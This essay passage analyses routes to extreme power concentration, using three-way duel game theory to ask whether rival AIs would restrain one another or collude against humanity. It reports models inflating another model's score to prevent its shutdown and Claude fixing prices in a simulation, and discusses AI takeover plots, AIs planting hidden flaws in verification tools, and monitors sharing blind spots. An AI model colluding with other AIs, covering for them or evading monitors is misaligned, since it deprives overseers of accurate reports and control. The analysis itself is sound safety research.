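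*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in November 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If there is an even chance that both conditions are met, the overall risk from this source is about 11 or 12 per cent. The risk of takeover by a misaligned AI would be additional.

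The number is a considered opinion, based partly on the author's gut estimates and partly on a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The author gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total. Routes in which a head of government takes part account for most of the 23 per cent. In the two likeliest, a democratic leader teams up with a top AI company, or an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI.

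Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for not putting this higher is that the government of the company's own country would notice its growing power and be able to intervene. The police can reach the company's staff, offices and data centres. This argument is strong as long as the government understands what the company is doing. In Cotra's scenario it doesn't, because the company keeps its best AI to itself and progress is so fast that a few months are enough. If she is right about the speed, 8 per cent may be too low, and outside inspection of internal models would reduce the risk more than any law about what companies may sell.

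But a government that sees the danger might choose to share in the power rather than stop it, which is why nonplus ranks an alliance between a president and a company so high. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought a partial or full government takeover of the AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then decide which values the most capable models had and who could use them. That would protect the country from an ambitious chief executive, but it would give the same AI to a president who could be just as ambitious and who already commands an army.

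## Whether rival AIs would restrain one another or join forces

A president with an obedient AI would be easier to stop if other people had AIs about as good. If several AIs were nearly equal in strength, each would also have a reason to keep the others from taking over, and that rivalry might keep people safe. A puzzle about a three-way duel shows how this protection could work and what would destroy it.

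### The three-way duel

In *Triple Duel*, Smith never misses, Brown hits 80 per cent of the time and Jones 50 per cent. They draw lots for the order of firing, then take turns firing one shot each until only one is alive.

Smith and Brown should aim at each other, because each would rather face Jones afterwards. Jones should fire into the air until one of them is dead. If he killed Smith, Brown would get the next shot at him, but if he waits, he will get the first shot at the survivor. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives the chance that someone with hit rate *x* who fires first will beat an opponent with hit rate *y*:

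*x* ÷ (*x* + *y* − *xy*).

Half the time, Smith fires before Brown and kills him. Jones then has one shot at Smith, so each has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise, Brown fires before Smith and has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. If Brown kills Smith, Jones fires first in their duel and wins 56 per cent of the time. If Brown misses, Smith kills him, and Jones again has one shot at Smith. Overall, Jones is the most likely to survive.

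Now suppose Smith and Brown agree to kill Jones before they turn on each other. Jones gains nothing by waiting, so he fires at Smith.

| Duellist | Hit rate | Survival, no agreement | Survival, agreement against Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| Brown | 80% | 18% | 55% |
| Jones | 50% | 52% | 2% |

The agreement helps both Smith and Brown, but each would do better to break it as soon as his turn came. If Smith fires first and keeps his word, he kills Jones, and Brown then has an 80 per cent chance of killing Smith. By shooting Brown instead, Smith would raise his own chance of survival from 20 per cent to 50. If Brown fired first, he could likewise raise his from about 16 per cent to 36 by shooting at Smith. Jones is therefore safe only as long as the other two can't make binding promises. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) quotes the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams,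 who found that "the fragility of pacts" was a feature of many versions of the duel.

The advantage of being weak is less robust. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral choose the next shooter at random before every shot. With the same hit rates, the worst shot survives 36 per cent of the time, the middle one 35 and the best 29. If the two better shots both aim at the worst, his chance of surviving falls to 8.5 per cent. In another version, a hit converts the target to the shooter's opinion instead of killing him. The best shot's opinion wins most often, 39 per cent of the time, and the worst shot's only 23 per cent, because every hit adds someone to the shooter's side. A contest among AIs might be more like this second version, since an AI that defeated a rival could take over the rival's computers.

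Even an alliance of all the other players may not stop one who is far enough ahead. In an example from *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024), three players with hit rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent all fire at a fourth, who hits 70 per cent of the time. The fourth still wins between 49 and 67 per cent of the time, depending on who shoots first.

The strong can also sometimes cooperate without a binding agreement. Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev (2024), in *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, study a three-way duel in which nobody wins anything if all three players hold their fire in succession. If the two best shots have their turns before the worst, they can both hold their fire and force him to shoot at one of them. The best shot can then have the highest chance of survival. This works only in that firing order, and even then the two best shots may fire at each other,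 as they usually do in such duels.

### What could make a deal binding

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicted that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He expects them to trust one another because each could reason about another's code and check what it would do before relying on it. Humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

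Such a check could work through a simple program that cooperates if the other side is running exactly the same program and fights otherwise. If two AIs let this program decide for them, they will cooperate, and neither can cheat, because changing a single line would make the other fight.

Today's models are much harder to check. Each consists of billions of numbers, and even its developers can predict little about its behaviour from examining them. An AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running. Superintelligences might manage both the checking and the proof, but less capable AIs will come first, and Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to think these earlier systems could.

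Finnveden suggests a way for AIs to join forces that needs less trust. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin about defence, he says several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He expects them to make sure each keeps some bargaining power afterwards, perhaps by holding on to its own weapons and data centres.

Rival AIs can sometimes coexist without trusting one another. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 12, 10 and 8. None can make a binding promise, and any group can destroy everyone outside it if it is stronger than all of them combined. Any two could destroy the third, but the stronger of the two would then destroy its partner, so the weaker one should refuse to take part.

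If humanity is added with a strength of 1, it is useless as an ally, because in any alliance of humanity and two AIs, one of the AIs is stronger than the other two members together. The three AIs can get rid of humanity and be as safe from one another as before. But if humanity's strength is 3, it can join the two weaker AIs against the strongest. None of these allies could overpower the other two, and the weaker AIs would have to share the spoils with humanity instead of with a stronger AI. Humanity could therefore be weaker than every AI and still have enough power to be worth having as an ally.

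European colonial history has examples of both outcomes. The European powers had fought one another for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without any African state taking part. Ethiopia bought guns from competing European suppliers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

AIs might not need to discuss a revolt to take part in one together. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to two criminals who agree to say that they were in a café at the time of the crime. If the criminals know each other well enough, they will give the police the same answer about what they ate without rehearsing it. Similarly, each AI might join a revolt because it correctly predicted that the others would. Wrong guesses become more likely as the number of plotters grows. If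 each of 20 AIs independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing what the others expected, all 20 would do so only 36 per cent of the time. That figure would not apply to copies of one model, because their guesses would not be independent.

### An AI that sides with people

Any member of a plot could also gain by betraying it. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of all future resources, because a successful plot would bring it only a third. If the plot had a 90 per cent chance of success, joining it would give the AI an expected 30 per cent of those resources. Siding with humanity would be worth more if the chance of both winning and receiving the promised share was above 37.5 per cent.

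Davidson added that a single informer could expose all the other AIs. He thinks people may also be better placed to make credible promises, because they can use legal institutions that they intend to uphold. AIs that are plotting a revolt are already lying and breaking the law, so they have less reason to believe one another. People might not have to offer much, because an AI that cared less about each extra resource as it acquired more might prefer a small, safe share to a gamble on a large one.

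Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they could neither verify nor enforce it. The AI would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. If they asked the AI for tools to verify or enforce the deal, it would supply ones with hidden flaws. Even a mathematical proof that a tool was safe might exploit a bug in the program that checked it.

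Ruthenis's objection is very strong if the AI has no rivals left. If it still has rivals, it would lose people's help by betraying them, and the other AIs would see that it breaks its promises. People would therefore be safer with a bargain that left several AIs in place than with one that helped a single AI defeat the rest.

Finnveden thinks people would probably not make AIs a credible offer of a large share, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. A few individuals could promise money, but they would find it hard to give AIs legal rights that later governments were unlikely to cancel. He also expects that, once AIs passed some level of capability, people could not tell which one was telling the truth when each accused the others. Davidson thinks some evidence would be easy to understand, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

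### Whether people can keep AIs apart

Drexler thinks people can make collusion unlikely by how they use AI. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, also from 2022, he argues that plots are fragile among AIs that differ in their knowledge, abilities and tasks, share no history and cannot communicate freely. For example, a company could ask several unrelated systems to design a factory and reward others for finding faults in their designs. An AI that does one job and then stops has little to gain from a conspiracy whose benefits would come years later. One honest critic can be enough to expose a dangerous design. If five critics each had an independent 70 per cent chance of joining a plot, all five would join only about 17 per cent of the time.

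Having AIs monitor one another while limiting their memory and communication suits work that people can divide into separate jobs. But many customers want agents that remember past work, message one another and run for days, and the agents in one product often come from the same model. A dictator may similarly have several security services spy on one another, which can keep the dictator in power for years but doesn't always prevent a coup.

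Models have sometimes cooperated against people's interests without being told to. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals in the vending-machine simulation. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that models from several companies sometimes inflated another model's performance score when a low score would have led to its shutdown. Neither case is close to a bid for power. The price-fixing served Claude's assigned goal of making money, and the models that inflated scores may have been imitating loyalty found in human writing.

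There is better evidence that similar training makes models fail in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

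Models with the same origin may also influence one another in ways that people can't see. In *Subliminal Learning*, from the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, but generally only if both had started from the same base model.

These results support Drexler's advice to use varied systems, but they also suggest that AIs from rival companies vary less than one might hope. If every company's monitoring AI fails to detect the same trick, an attacker can get past all of them even if the AIs are not colluding.

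### One AI or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single dominant AI is, given that at least one power-seeking AI exists. In their basic model, a second such AI appears some time after the first. If *L* is this lag, *A* the time the first AI needs to carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second, and *D* the time the second needs to set up a defence, the first AI wins outright if

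*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes 6 days on average and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3. The second AI is then usually ready after 18 days, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. Development time doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both AIs. A fast takeoff would therefore favour a single winner only if it lengthened the lag or the defence time, or shortened the attack time. In these terms, Davidson's view that a six-month lag need not be fatal depends on *A* being several years.

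Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals should often defend itself before attacking, because otherwise an unseen leader might destroy it. Additional rivals make attacking less attractive, since an AI would have to defeat them all to become the single winner. An AI with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only about a 35 per cent chance of beating all ten.

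Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer for humanity than one, though they warn that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then be safe 10 per cent of the time, while about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many trustworthy AIs people would need. If there were 20 AIs and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the results would be:

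| Trustworthy AIs needed | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 6 | 1% |

If people needed more than four trustworthy AIs out of 20, they would be safer relying on just one. Similar training could also make all the AIs trustworthy or none of them, as Demski's remark about companies using the same methods suggests. In that case, 20 AIs would be no safer than one.

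### Whether a crowded world makes power less tempting

The polarity model assumes that AIs seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether we can predict this without knowing an AI's goals. He imagines an AI that has randomly chosen goals and always picks the option it expects to serve them best. If most such AIs would pursue power, power is a default aim.

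Tarsney finds some truth in this idea, but he proves that we can't always rank an AI's options by how much power they bring. For example, a satellite network may give its owner more or less power than a chain of hospitals, depending on what the owner wants to achieve. The prediction is more reliable for an AI with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it wants.

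An AI surrounded by strong rivals would rarely have that chance, so there is less reason to assume it would try to take control. The blog essay *A Dark Forest of ASIs* suggests that AIs might even avoid collecting too many resources, for fear that others would notice and destroy them. Ferguson's duel has a similar result. If three players choose their own hit rates one after another, and chance decides who fires each shot, the first should choose 50 per cent even though 100 is available, because the players aim at their most accurate opponent.

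But an AI that only pretended to be weak would get the same protection. And if several AIs could overthrow humanity together, they could again gain near-absolute power. Having many rivals is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI would attempt a takeover alone than to doubt that it would join one.

### Losing control without a winner

People could lose control even if no AI attacked them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI filled these roles, a government could tax AI companies, defend itself with machines and lose little by ignoring its citizens. Some governments funded by oil already have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Each change could also make the next easier, since companies that no longer needed workers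 could use their profits to influence the law.

Competition among AIs and their owners helps to prevent a single winner, but it would also push people out faster, even if nobody planned it. A firm that kept human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down might fall behind its neighbours.

Human bargaining power could fall quickly even if nobody became poorer. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of all income, and the total amount paid in wages stays the same while all other income doubles every year. After five years, wages would be less than 5 per cent of all income. Workers could buy as much as before, but a strike would be much less of a threat. In the example of the three AIs, this would be like humanity's strength falling from 3 to 1.

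If AIs reliably did what people asked, citizens might be able to prevent this. Their AI advisers could warn them, and they could vote to tax the machines and share the proceeds. Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries since discovering a major oilfield in 1969, but it was already a well-established democracy and still needed its citizens to work and serve in the army. People who own shares in AI companies would also depend on courts and police to protect their property. Hanson's example of retired people offers these shareholders limited reassurance. Most workers have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves, so they have a reason to respect pensioners' property that AIs would not share.

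A gradual process would give people years to notice and react, which they might not have in a sudden takeover. But they might not know when to act, because each step could look like an improvement. A country that replaced its tax inspectors with AI would get cheaper and probably fairer tax collection, and its citizens might not object until AI had replaced the army too.

### Dangerous technology in many hands

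As more people get powerful AI, more of them may be able to make terrible weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Suppose each holder of such a weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in any year. With nine holders, the number of countries with nuclear weapons today, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.9 per cent a year. With 1,000 holders it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain.

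Deterrence does little against attackers who are willing to die or expect to remain anonymous. Defenders would have to prepare for every cheap weapon that a superintelligence could design, while an attacker would need only one that worked. A developer who releases an open-weight model by mistake also can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

Some people therefore think it would be safer for a few governments, perhaps only those of the United States and China, to control the most powerful AIs and stop anyone else from building them. Voters and legislatures could share control over those few AIs, so political power would not have to be as concentrated as the technology. Threats of sabotage such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also be easier to maintain with only a few projects to watch.

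But the governments in charge would need enough power to find and stop every forbidden project, and their searches would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. An ambitious president could use that power against everyone else, just as Buterin warned that a powerful AI could. The calculation about 1,000 holders also assumes that nobody limits the weapons themselves. For example, a person with a design for a virus still needs DNA, and the companies that make it can check what their customers order.

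Governments have also limited the spread of dangerous technology without putting one authority in charge. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Treaties, alliances and pressure from the great powers have helped to keep the number to nine. But inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, whereas a thief could carry a powerful AI model away on a few hard drives.
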